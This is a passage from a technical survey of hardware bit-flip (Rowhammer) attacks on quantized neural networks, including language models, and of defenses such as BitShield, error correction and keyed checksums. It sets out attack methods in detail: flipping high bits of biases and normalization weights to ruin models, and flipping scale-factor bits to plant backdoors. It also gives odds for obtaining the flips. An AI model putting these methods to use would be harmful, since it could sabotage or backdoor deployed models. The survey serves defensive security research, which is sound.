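Chen and colleagues simulated attacks on ten compiled programs with floating-point weights. They modeled five levels of memory vulnerability, from 0.16 to 65 flippable bits per million. The attackers knew the model, the defense and the positions of the weak cells. An attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without being detected or crashing the program.

| Attacker | Success without defense | Success with BitShield |
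|---|---|---|
| Code, greatest damage | 100% | 0% |
| Code, damage just large enough | 100% | 0% |
| Weights | 96.2% | 7.5% |

The paper's headline figure, a mitigation rate of 97.51%, is the average of these three rows. Of the 5,000 attacks on code, 2,346 failed because the attacker found no usable bit, 1,257 triggered a canary and 1,254 triggered the guard. The other 143 did too little damage.

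The attacker who targeted weights used progressive bit search and avoided the bits that most influence the guard. This worked best against a GoogLeNet for CIFAR-10, where 24.8% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker avoided up to 90% of the bits, the average success rate rose to 15.3%. After successful attacks, accuracy averaged 54%, compared with 11% on unprotected models. Chen and colleagues left out T-BFA, which makes the network misclassify one class, because they consider such attackers more constrained. The example above suggests a targeted attack on the last layer could be harder to detect.

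BitShield slowed the programs by 2.47% on average. The largest slowdown was 8.22%, for a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, because its last layer has 1,000 outputs. Chen and colleagues checked two models for false alarms. The guard raised none on the models' test images and flagged at most 1.32% of images from unrelated datasets.

A direct check works better for protecting weights alone. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, NeuroPots stopped every weight attack and BitShield stopped 92.5% of them, although NeuroPots was slower and lowered clean accuracy. An owner could combine the two ideas by including the weights in the checksum that BitShield ties to the guard, but the program would then have to read all the weights once more on every run.

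BitShield also works only for compiled models. As Abumandour and colleagues point out, this excludes the many models that run in PyTorch, TensorFlow or llama.cpp.

### Why any bit of a bias will do

CoarseHammer, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues on biases and normalization weights, requires no knowledge of the model's weights, gradients or data.

A quantized layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds up the products in a 32-bit integer. One unit of this sum equals the weights' scale factor times the activations' scale factor. To add the bias without converting it, the model stores it as a 32-bit integer in the same units. With scale factors of 0.01 and 0.02, one unit is 0.0002, and the model stores a bias of 0.5 as 2,500. Flipping bit k, counting from 0, raises or lowers the bias by 0.0002 × 2^k.

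| Flipped bit | Change in the bias |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 |
| 8 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 210 |
| 31 | 429,000 |

If the layer's outputs also have a scale factor of 0.02, their 8 bits cover only the range from −2.56 to 2.54. Flipping any of the top 17 bits shifts the bias by more than the width of that range. The layer adds the bias to every output of its channel, so the channel gets stuck at or near one end of its range, whatever the input.

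The size of the change doesn't depend on the bias's original value, and more than half of the bits in this example would work, so the attacker has no reason to read the weights or rank the bits. Further training doesn't help the defender, because it changes the biases' values but not their format.

Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in six convolutional networks and recorded the squared change in the outputs. The squared change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor (the array of all biases in a layer) as for the median tensor of 8-bit weights, or roughly 8 to 110 times without the squaring. In ResNet-18, a single flip in the high-precision tensors typically lowered accuracy by 75 points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights typically didn't lower it.

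Language models usually have few biases, but they keep their normalization weights as floating-point numbers. Each weight rescales a whole channel, and flipping its top exponent bit can make the weight enormous.

### Success rates and odds

Abumandour and colleagues first assumed that the attacker can flip any bit in the high-precision tensors, and picked the bits at random. They counted an attack as successful if the model then did no better than always guessing the most common class. The attack succeeded within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs on each of the six convolutional networks, and within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs on each of four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The hardest models to break were ResNet-50 among the convolutional networks and Qwen2.5-1.5B among the language models, with medians of 14 and 24 flips in successful runs, respectively.

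By contrast, spreading 64 flips over all the bits of a model hardly changed typical accuracy on five of the six convolutional networks. On four of the networks, CoarseHammer needed fewer flips than progressive bit search, with medians of 2 to 4 instead of 6 to 19. Storing the weights in fewer bits didn't protect against the attack, as Llama-3.2-3B failed in 96% of runs with both 6-bit and 4-bit weights.

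Accepting any bit also makes suitable memory much easier to find. Suppose the attacker has mapped m pages, and each cell can flip with probability p. The chance of being able to flip one particular bit is about m × p. If the target pages contain L useful bits each on average, the chance of flipping at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^(m × L)

If an attacker maps one gibibyte of memory (262,144 pages) and one memory cell in 100 million is weak, the chance of being able to flip one exact bit is only 0.0026. The chance of being able to flip at least one bit in the high-precision tensors is between 0.948 and 1.000, depending on the network. The 0.948 corresponds to about 1,130 useful bits per page, or only 35 biases. By the same formula, an attacker who knows the 12,070 vulnerable code bits of the compiled ResNet-50 has about a 94% chance of being able to flip at least one of them, if they are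 spread evenly over its 11 pages of code.

One flip isn't always enough to ruin a model. In simulated memory with this very low rate of weak cells, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs, depending on the network. Neither progressive bit search, nor a version of it adapted to the available weak cells, nor B3FA ever succeeded. On a real desktop computer whose memory has target row refresh, the typical attack reduced all four language models to chance accuracy on MMLU and cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.1% to 21.6%.

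These results suggest that defenses tested only on weights may not protect biases, though not all of them fail. HammerDodger moves the channels around, which only puts a different bias on the weak cell, and this attack works on any bias. However, HammerDodger also regularly tests the model on reference images, so it would probably detect such severe damage and reload the model. Error-correcting memory covers biases as well as weights and repairs any isolated flip. Abumandour and colleagues tested two other defenses, but neither of these.

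### Range restriction

Ranger, a range restriction method, records the largest value that each activation layer produces on part of the training data. When the model runs, Ranger reduces any larger value to that limit. This helps when a flipped exponent bit turns an activation of 3 into 10^38, because the next layer receives only the limit, such as 8.

Ranger did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six convolutional networks. An 8-bit layer already clips its outputs to the range that 8 bits can hold, and in 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's limits matched that range. The flipped bias holds its channel at the limit, so every value is allowed even though the channel no longer carries any information.

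Abumandour and colleagues also tried stricter limits, with a separate range for each channel after every operation. The attack still succeeded in 96.8% to 100% of runs on five networks, but its success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 89.8% to 66.5%.

Checking the stored parameters looks more promising than checking the activations. Abumandour's master's thesis, *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (2024), did this for floating-point models. His program compares each parameter with the smallest and largest in the original model and, if it lies outside that range, sets its top exponent bit to 0. In a small speech-recognition network, the share of parameters in which one flip could halve accuracy fell from 50.6% to 2.3%. The check added an average of 2.46% to the running time across the models tested.

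A similar check might work for integer biases without any extra storage. If every bias in a layer is smaller than 4,096 in magnitude, the top 20 bits of each stored number are all zeros for a positive bias and all ones for a negative one. A single bit that differs from the other 19 would reveal a flip, and the program could flip it back. In the example above, the worst flip the check would miss would change a bias by only 0.41. Neither study tested this method.

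### DeepDyve

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) runs a much smaller network alongside the main one and compares their answers. If the two disagree, the main network processes the input again. This removes a reported 90% of the risk from faults, with an overhead of around 10%.

Running the main network a second time helps if the fault was temporary, such as a wrong result from a single calculation, but a flipped bias stays in memory and causes the same mistake again. In Abumandour and colleagues' test, DeepDyve flagged 9% of inputs before the attack. After 20 flips in each of the two networks, it flagged more than 96% but could not restore the right answers.

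The test was harsh in one respect, because DeepDyve assumes that the attacker doesn't damage the checker. Abumandour and colleagues reply that an attacker could find the checker's biases in the same way as the main network's. If the checker stayed intact, the system could at least use the checker's less accurate answers while reloading the main network.

DeepDyve still works as an alarm. A jump from 9% to 96% is clear after a few dozen inputs, and the program could then reload the model instead of running it again. A targeted attack that affects only a few images would go unnoticed among the false alarms, as it would with BARE-AI. The checker in this test was also half the size of the main network, so it would probably slow the system by more than 10%.

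### Scale factors

CoarseHammer ruins the whole model, which its owner will eventually notice. Flipping a bit in a scale factor can make an attack more selective. For example, if the stored weights 85, −20 and 12 share a scale factor of 0.01, a bit flip in its exponent that doubles it changes the actual weights from 0.85, −0.20 and 0.12 to 1.70, −0.40 and 0.24. The stored integers don't change, so a checksum over them still matches.

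*Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to plant backdoors in quantized vision transformers, which are image models built like language models. The attack searches for scale-factor bits that, when flipped, make the model misclassify images containing a certain trigger. With 50 flips, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on all five models tested, while earlier attacks typically stayed below 80%. It matched or beat the best earlier attack's success rate with 8 to 20 times fewer flips. The flips are at least 4 kilobytes apart, so no memory page needs more than one.

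This attack depends on flipping particular bits, unlike CoarseHammer, so the odds for exact bits apply. If 33 cells per million are weak, an attacker who has mapped one gibibyte can expect about nine pages with a weak cell in any given position. Fifty exact flips are therefore conceivable on an ordinary module, but not on a very resistant one.

### An attack on robustness to crafted inputs

A defense can also fail to protect a property of the model that nobody measures. In *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) attacked four small image classifiers that had "algorithmic" protection. This protection is a training method called TRADES, which teaches a network to classify images correctly despite tiny, deliberate changes to them but isn't a defense against bit flips.

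The attack searches for bit flips that weaken this robustness but hardly affect performance on ordinary images. For each bit, it calculates gradients for both robustness and the ordinary loss, and uses them to choose which bits to flip.

| Network | Flips | Accuracy before and after | Robustness without TRADES | With TRADES | After the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3 | 30 | 99.1%, 98.4% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 |
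| FCN-2 | 49 | 89.4%, 89.0% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 |
| LeNet-5 | 71 | 79.8%, 78.9% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 |
| AlexNet | 101 | 72.6%, 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 |

The flips removed 81% to 89% of the robustness that the special training had added, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so an owner who tested the network only on such images would hardly notice the damage.

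All these flips hit ordinary 8-bit weights, so a hash of every layer would reveal them. Defenses that check a model's outputs on normal inputs, such as HammerDodger with its reference images, are most at risk. The experiment was only a simulation, and it assumed that the attacker could flip every chosen bit.

### The cost of protecting the small tensors

In his thesis, Abumandour measured the overhead of protecting the high-precision tensors by keeping three copies of each. Whenever the model runs, the program compares the copies, uses the value that at least two of them share and overwrites any copy that differs.

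The table shows how much data the program has to copy and how often 32 random flips in the high-precision tensors reduced a model's accuracy by at least a tenth. With three copies, the flips could hit any of them.

| Model | High-precision data | Whole model | Success, one copy | Success, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoEncoder | 6.5 KB | 270 KB | 97.2% | 0% |
| DS-CNN | 2.3 KB | 56 KB | 100% | 0.4% |
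| MobileNetV1 | 10.6 KB | 325 KB | 89.8% | 0% |
| ResNet-8 | 1.4 KB | 96 KB | 100% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 111 KB | 26 MB | 52.8% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 41 KB | 7.3 MB | 99.0% | 0.7% |

The copies increased storage by 3.7% on average and 8.2% at most. The average includes GPT-2, a 124-megabyte model with 432 kilobytes of such data. Running time rose by 0.3% on average and 1.36% at most in a simulation of a small 1-gigahertz processor. Abumandour didn't measure running time for GPT-2 or on a graphics card.

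Seven of the 1,000 attacks on DenseNet-121 succeeded, which is more than expected. To outvote the correct value, two flips have to hit the same bit in different copies. With 32 flips spread over three 41-kilobyte copies, this should happen in about one run in 1,000. Abumandour doesn't explain the difference.

Random flips are also a mild test, because an informed attacker would aim for the same bit in two copies. On an ordinary module with about nine suitable pages per position, an attacker who can control where the copies go has a good chance of finding two such pages. Abumandour acknowledges that this could defeat the vote, and suggests that hardware could place the copies at random locations or that the owner could keep five copies.

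A keyed code would probably be a better choice, and the owner would need only one spare copy for repairs. No published test seems to have measured a keyed code limited to these tensors, but its overhead can be roughly estimated. The normalization weights of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models that CoarseHammer ruined, fill at most 289 pages, or about 1.2 megabytes. At *ModelShield*'s speed of about 25 gigabytes per second, hashing them would take 47 microseconds. An H200 takes at least 540 microseconds to read the model's 2.6 billion 8-bit weights for one token. Checking the normalization weights for every token would add at most 9% to the time per token, and checking them every ten tokens would add less than 1% on average.

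Scale factors are a small target only if there are few of them. A model with one scale factor per layer has perhaps a few hundred, but many language model formats use one for each block of weights. With a 16-bit scale factor for every 32 weights, a 7-billion-parameter model has 219 million scale factors, which take up 438 megabytes. Storing two extra copies of them would make the model about 12% larger. In such a format, it makes more sense to protect the scale factors with whatever code already covers the weights.

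## How the defenses compare, and how to test one against an informed attacker

No study has run all these defenses against the same attacks on the same models and machines. The table combines results from separate tests, and each overhead and flip count applies only to the model or machine in its row, so figures in different rows are not directly comparable. Even without a defense, the average number of flips needed to ruin an 8-bit ResNet-20 ranged from 13 to 30 across studies.

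| Defense | Protects | Must be trusted | Storage and time | Clean accuracy lost | Retraining | Flips in tests | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction (RTX A6000) | all data on the card | memory controller | 6.25%; up to 10% | none | no | real | 94 uncorrectable errors, 1 silent corruption |
| DNN-Defender (VGG-11) | rows with listed bits | controller, operating system | 0.02% of chip area; slowdown unknown | none | no | simulated | 6 times as many extra flips with 8,000 bits protected |
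| HammerDodger (ResNet-18) | positions of weights | software, clean copy on disk | 1.4% time, plus reloads | none | no | simulated | repeated hammering not tested |
| RADAR (ResNet-18) | mainly top bits of weights | key, grouping, signatures | 5.6 KB; 1.8% | none | no | simulated | one extra flip (language models) |
| HASHTAG (ResNet-18) | 2 of 21 layers | hash table, reading order, signatures | under 5 KB; 0.4% | none | no | simulated | avoiding checked layers not tested |
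| LIMA | all 8-bit weights | grouping | no storage; time not reported | up to 0.42 points | no | simulated | evaded with about 105 flips |
| NeuroPots (ResNet-34) | decoy weights | decoy positions, clean copy | 99 KB; 5.1% | 1.5 points | optional | simulated | all detected, 64–90% repaired (six models) |
| BARE-AI | activations | counters, clean profile | under 4% of chip area; about 10% | none | no | simulated | at least 93.8% detected |
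| Clustered weights (ResNet-20) | weights | nothing secret | none | 1.7 points | yes | simulated | 42 flips instead of 20 |
| RA-BNN (ResNet-18, ImageNet) | weights | nothing secret | 22% smaller; time not reported | 8.2 points | yes | simulated | smoother gradients not tested |
| DeepNcode (4-bit ResNet-20) | encoded weights | decoded copy | 75–125%; 37% | none | no | simulated | not tested |
| Output codes (ResNet-20) | class predictions | nothing secret | little | 2.0 points | yes | simulated | 282 flips instead of 28 |
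| Aegis (VGG16) | class predictions | random numbers | 12%; runs faster | 0.3–2 points | added parts only | real and simulated | 31–41% of attacks succeed (two models) |
| ObfusBFA (ResNet-20) | positions of weights | random layout | 6.6% time | 0.02 points | no | simulated | weak test only |
| Forget and Rewire | 8-bit weights | rewiring plan | 2.7–9.3%; up to 2.5% | 0.1–2 points | no | simulated | 1.68 times as many flips |
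| Rotated Robustness (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8-bit linear weights | rotation settings | 0.1%; 4.8% per token | small | no | simulated | withstood 100 flips; no purpose-built attack |
| BitShield (compiled models) | code, final outputs | checksum, guard limits | 2.5% time | none | no | simulated | 0% of code attacks and 7.5% of weight attacks succeed |
| SANAI | top bits of sensitive layers | key, other layers | no storage; 0.41% of chip area | small | no | simulated | 23 times as many errors |
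| Three copies | biases, normalization weights | two of three copies | 3.7%; 0.3% | none | no | simulated | aimed pairs not tested |

Of these defenses, only error-correcting memory has been tested against an adaptive attacker on real hardware. Aegis was also tested with bit flips in real memory, but the attack was not adaptive.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen tested several defenses on the same eight language models, which allows a fairer comparison. Forget and Rewire failed within 46 flips on every model, but they rewired far fewer weights than its designers recommend. A plain Hadamard rotation failed after 40, 43 and 80 flips on the three smallest models. Rotated Robustness lasted 79 flips on one of these, 99 on another and more than 100 on the third. Neither rotation failed within 100 flips on the five larger models.

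### How defenses fail

A checksum can miss errors that cancel out. Li and colleagues tested RADAR with a million sets of ten random top-bit flips in a layer of 512 weights. With groups of 32 weights, about one set in 100,000 went undetected. But an attacker who knew the key and the grouping could hide a ruinous flip by adding one more that cancels it in the checksum, so random trials are weak evidence of how well RADAR resists a deliberate attack. LIMA's sums and BitShield's code checksum have the same weakness.

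An attacker can also choose targets outside the protected set. CoarseHammer flips bits in biases and normalization weights, and other attacks change scale factors. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* reports that attacks on program code needed 1.4 flips on average, while earlier attacks on weights needed 12 to 24.

SANAI protects the top bits of the most sensitive layers with an error-correcting code and stores the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers. This takes no extra storage, but there is only room for enough check bits to cover at most about 48% of a model. SANAI also leaves a gap by assuming that errors hit only the protected layers, not the layers that carry the check bits.

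That assumption matters for its main result, that accuracy stays within about one point of normal when 12% of the bits flip. In its stronger setting, the code protects each block of 48 data bits with 88 check bits and corrects up to 12 errors per block. If only the data bits are exposed, a block contains about six errors on average, and by the binomial formula only 0.35% of blocks have more than 12. If the check bits had the same error rate, a block would contain about 16 errors, and the code could not correct most blocks. Rowhammer flips are far rarer than 12%, but an attacker can concentrate them. Error correction on Nvidia's cards fails in the same way when three flips fall into one block.

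Many designers tested their defense against only one search method. Li and colleagues considered only progressive bit search because they regarded it as the strongest attack at the time. NeuroPots and HASHTAG also rely on the attacker following gradients. Stutz and colleagues found with their own attack that the choice of search can change the result even between two gradient-based searches.

Recovery can add to the damage. RADAR ruined language models by erasing too many groups of weights, and BARE-AI can overwrite correct weights after a false alarm. An attacker can also use up an Nvidia card's spare memory rows by forcing repeated repairs.

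### A test procedure

Researchers who study adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier) have learned not to trust standard attacks as a test of a defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses and found that seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker. They broke six of these seven completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 more, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. They concluded that each defense needs an attack designed for it.

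Two of their techniques apply directly to bit flips. If part of a network has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation to calculate gradients. This would suit RA-BNN, whose sign function blocks most gradients. If a defense makes random choices, the attacker can average the gradients over many of them, much as the adaptive attacks on Aegis add up the loss over all exits.

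A test of a bit-flip defense should follow these steps:

1. **State the fault domain.** Liu and Chen do this clearly, and they count every stored bit that differs from the original.
2. **Include the small tensors and the defense's own data.** Biases, normalization weights, scale factors and program code belong in the fault domain if they are in the same memory. So do signatures, keys and rotation settings. If the defense keeps some of these on the processor chip, the test should confirm that they really stay there.
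3. **Rerun the search on the defended model.** Liu and Chen ran a new search for each defense and recalculated the gradients after every flip. Replaying flips chosen for the original model, as in the main ObfusBFA tests, measures only whether an old attack still works.
4. **Let the attacker know the defense.** The results should cover an attacker who knows the mechanism but not the secrets, and one who knows both. This reveals how much the protection depends on secrecy.
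5. **Try several kinds of attack.** These should include a gradient search, a search that doesn't use gradients, a targeted attack, and an attack on the suspected weak point, such as pairs of flips that cancel out.
6. **Report the number of flips and whether real memory could supply them.** Absolute counts are more useful than multiples. For a defense that detects or repairs damage, the report should also give the false alarms and the accuracy after repair.
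7. **Measure the overhead on the hardware that will run the model.** RADAR added little time on a simulated Arm processor but more than doubled the time that Qwen2.5-7B took to generate text on an H200.

### Whether memory can supply the flips

The answer to step 6 depends heavily on how freely the attacker can place the victim's pages. Suppose an attack needs r exact flips in r different pages. The attacker has mapped m pages of memory, and each cell can flip with probability p. Abumandour and colleagues divide the mapped pages equally among the r flips, which gives a chance of success of

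(1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

For 13 flips, one gibibyte of mapped memory and 33 weak cells per million, the median in the survey they cite, the result is about 0.008%. But a real attacker doesn't have to reserve separate memory for each flip. If any mapped page can hold any of the victim's pages, the chance is approximately

(1 − (1 − p)^m)^r

which is 99.8%. An ordinary module can therefore look almost safe or almost hopeless depending on this one assumption. On the least vulnerable of the 40 modules in the survey, with 0.11 weak cells per million, 13 exact flips are practically impossible by either formula.

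The estimate should also include unwanted flips. At 33 weak cells per million, a 4-kilobyte page has one weak cell on average, so a page chosen for one weak cell will often contain another. The second cell's flip might cause a checksum mismatch or crash the program.

A test on a real machine avoids much of this guesswork. Abumandour and colleagues placed 16 prepared pages under the biases and normalization weights of models on a desktop computer. On average, 3 to 12 flips landed in the targeted data for convolutional networks, depending on the model, and 64 to 67 for language models. Crashes occurred in fewer than 3% of runs on the convolutional networks and in none on the language models. These counts include flips of any bit, so they are too high for an attack that needs particular ones.

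Flip rates could also rise above today's levels. Lin and colleagues report that, even before GPUThor, an attack called GDDRHammer had raised the published rate on the RTX A6000 from 16 to 758 flips per gigabyte.

### Proving that no flip works

Formal verification tries to prove that no bit flips within a given limit can change the model's answer. A failed attack can't prove this, because a better attack might succeed. Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for bit flips in quantized networks. The user specifies an image, how much each pixel may vary, and how many bits an attacker can flip in a single weight or bias. The verifier then checks every weight and bias in turn.

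It works with ranges instead of single numbers. Take the earlier toy network, which picks its first class as long as the product of one weight and its input is negative. The weight is stored as 1111, or −1, and the scale factor is 1/7. One flip can change the stored value to −5, −3, −2 or 7. Suppose the input can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1.

The verifier covers the three negative values with the range from −5 to −2. The product then lies between −0.79 and −0.26, so none of these flips can change the class. A stored value of 7 gives a product between 0.9 and 1.1, so the flip to 7 changes the class.

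The range also includes −4, which no single flip can produce. In a larger network, such extra values can prevent the verifier from proving that a safe weight is safe. When that happens, the verifier splits the range and tries again. If this also fails, it describes the network, the possible flips and the possible inputs as a system of equations and inequalities known as a mixed-integer linear program. A solver then either finds a flip that changes the answer or proves that none exists. This exact step works for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, but not for those with smooth activations.

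An attacker who can flip up to four bits of an 8-bit weight has 162 possible combinations of flips. In a test on a sample of weights and biases from 8-bit networks, checking each combination separately took about 488 hours on a graphics card, while using ranges took 15.

Zhang and colleagues' verifier resolved all 2,160 cases they tried on small digit classifiers with up to 52,460 parameters. In 120 of these cases, each weight had 8 bits, the attacker could flip one bit, and the image was fixed. The verifier proved 51 of the 120 safe and found a successful flip in the other 69. On networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it proved 14 of 165 cases safe, found a successful flip in 133, and ran out of time in 18. The solver had one hour per case.

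The largest networks they verified completely had about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters. The verifier resolved 632 of 720 cases and ran out of time on the rest. The range analysis alone took about 12 minutes for a fixed image and 34 minutes if the pixels could vary. ResNet-18 has about 90 times as many weights as the larger of these networks, and a 7-billion-parameter language model has about 54,000 times as many.

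The verifier also assumes that the attacker damages only one parameter. A network with 130,000 parameters has 8.4 billion pairs, and checking them all at the same speed would take more than four years for a single image. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks on more than one parameter and floating-point networks to future work. They expect the method to work on convolutional networks, but with less precise ranges.

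Even a complete proof covers only the chosen images and parameters. The verifier stores biases with the same 4 or 8 bits as the weights, so its proofs don't apply to models with the 32-bit biases that CoarseHammer attacks. The verifier also assumes that the scale factors and program code are intact.

### Which defenses combine well

Two defenses combine well if one handles flips that the other misses. For a large language model, error-correcting memory can repair isolated flips, a keyed code over all stored parameters can detect clusters of flips that the memory misses, and a rotation can limit the harm until the next check. None of these requires retraining, but nobody has published a test of all three together.

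Training a network to be less sensitive to weight changes also helps other defenses. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* describes a training method that penalizes sharp curvature in the loss, so that changing a weight raises the loss less. On its own, this method increased the number of flips needed to ruin a ResNet-18 from 13 to 31. In a ResNet-50 protected by NeuroPots, it made 30 decoys about as effective as 150 had been. Using fewer decoys cut the running time from 0.84 to 0.37 seconds and storage from 99 to 34 kilobytes.

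The same training raised accuracy after RADAR's repair from 81.1% to 88.2% for a ResNet-20 and from 60.2% to 64.9% for a ResNet-18. The paper describes the 15 flips in this test as random, but they were probably chosen, because they had reduced the ordinary ResNet-20's accuracy to 18.01%, exactly the figure that Li and colleagues report for ten chosen flips. For the CIFAR-10 models, the extra training required about ten times as much computation. Applying the method only to the last layers of a ResNet-50 cut the added computation to 18%.

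Crossfire, the defense for graph networks by Kummer and colleagues, combines decoys with hashes and can also correct individual bits in weights with implausible values. After a repair, it hashes the layer to check whether the original weights have been restored. This check would improve any defense that repairs weights by guessing.

Verification can reduce the overhead of checksums for a small network. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the parameters that the verifier can't prove safe, which may be as few as 0.01%. But the proof holds only if a single parameter is damaged, so an attacker might still do harm by changing several "safe" ones together.

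The defenses in other combinations mostly duplicate each other. If a keyed code covers all the weights, RADAR's signatures, HASHTAG's checks on selected layers and NeuroPots' decoys add almost nothing to detection. HammerDodger and ObfusBFA also overlap, since both move the weights to disrupt a prepared attack.

Some defenses interfere with each other. A rotation would spread out the large activations that make NeuroPots' decoys attractive to an attacker. Software that keeps moving the weights, such as HammerDodger, would make DNN-Defender's list of sensitive rows outdated after every move.
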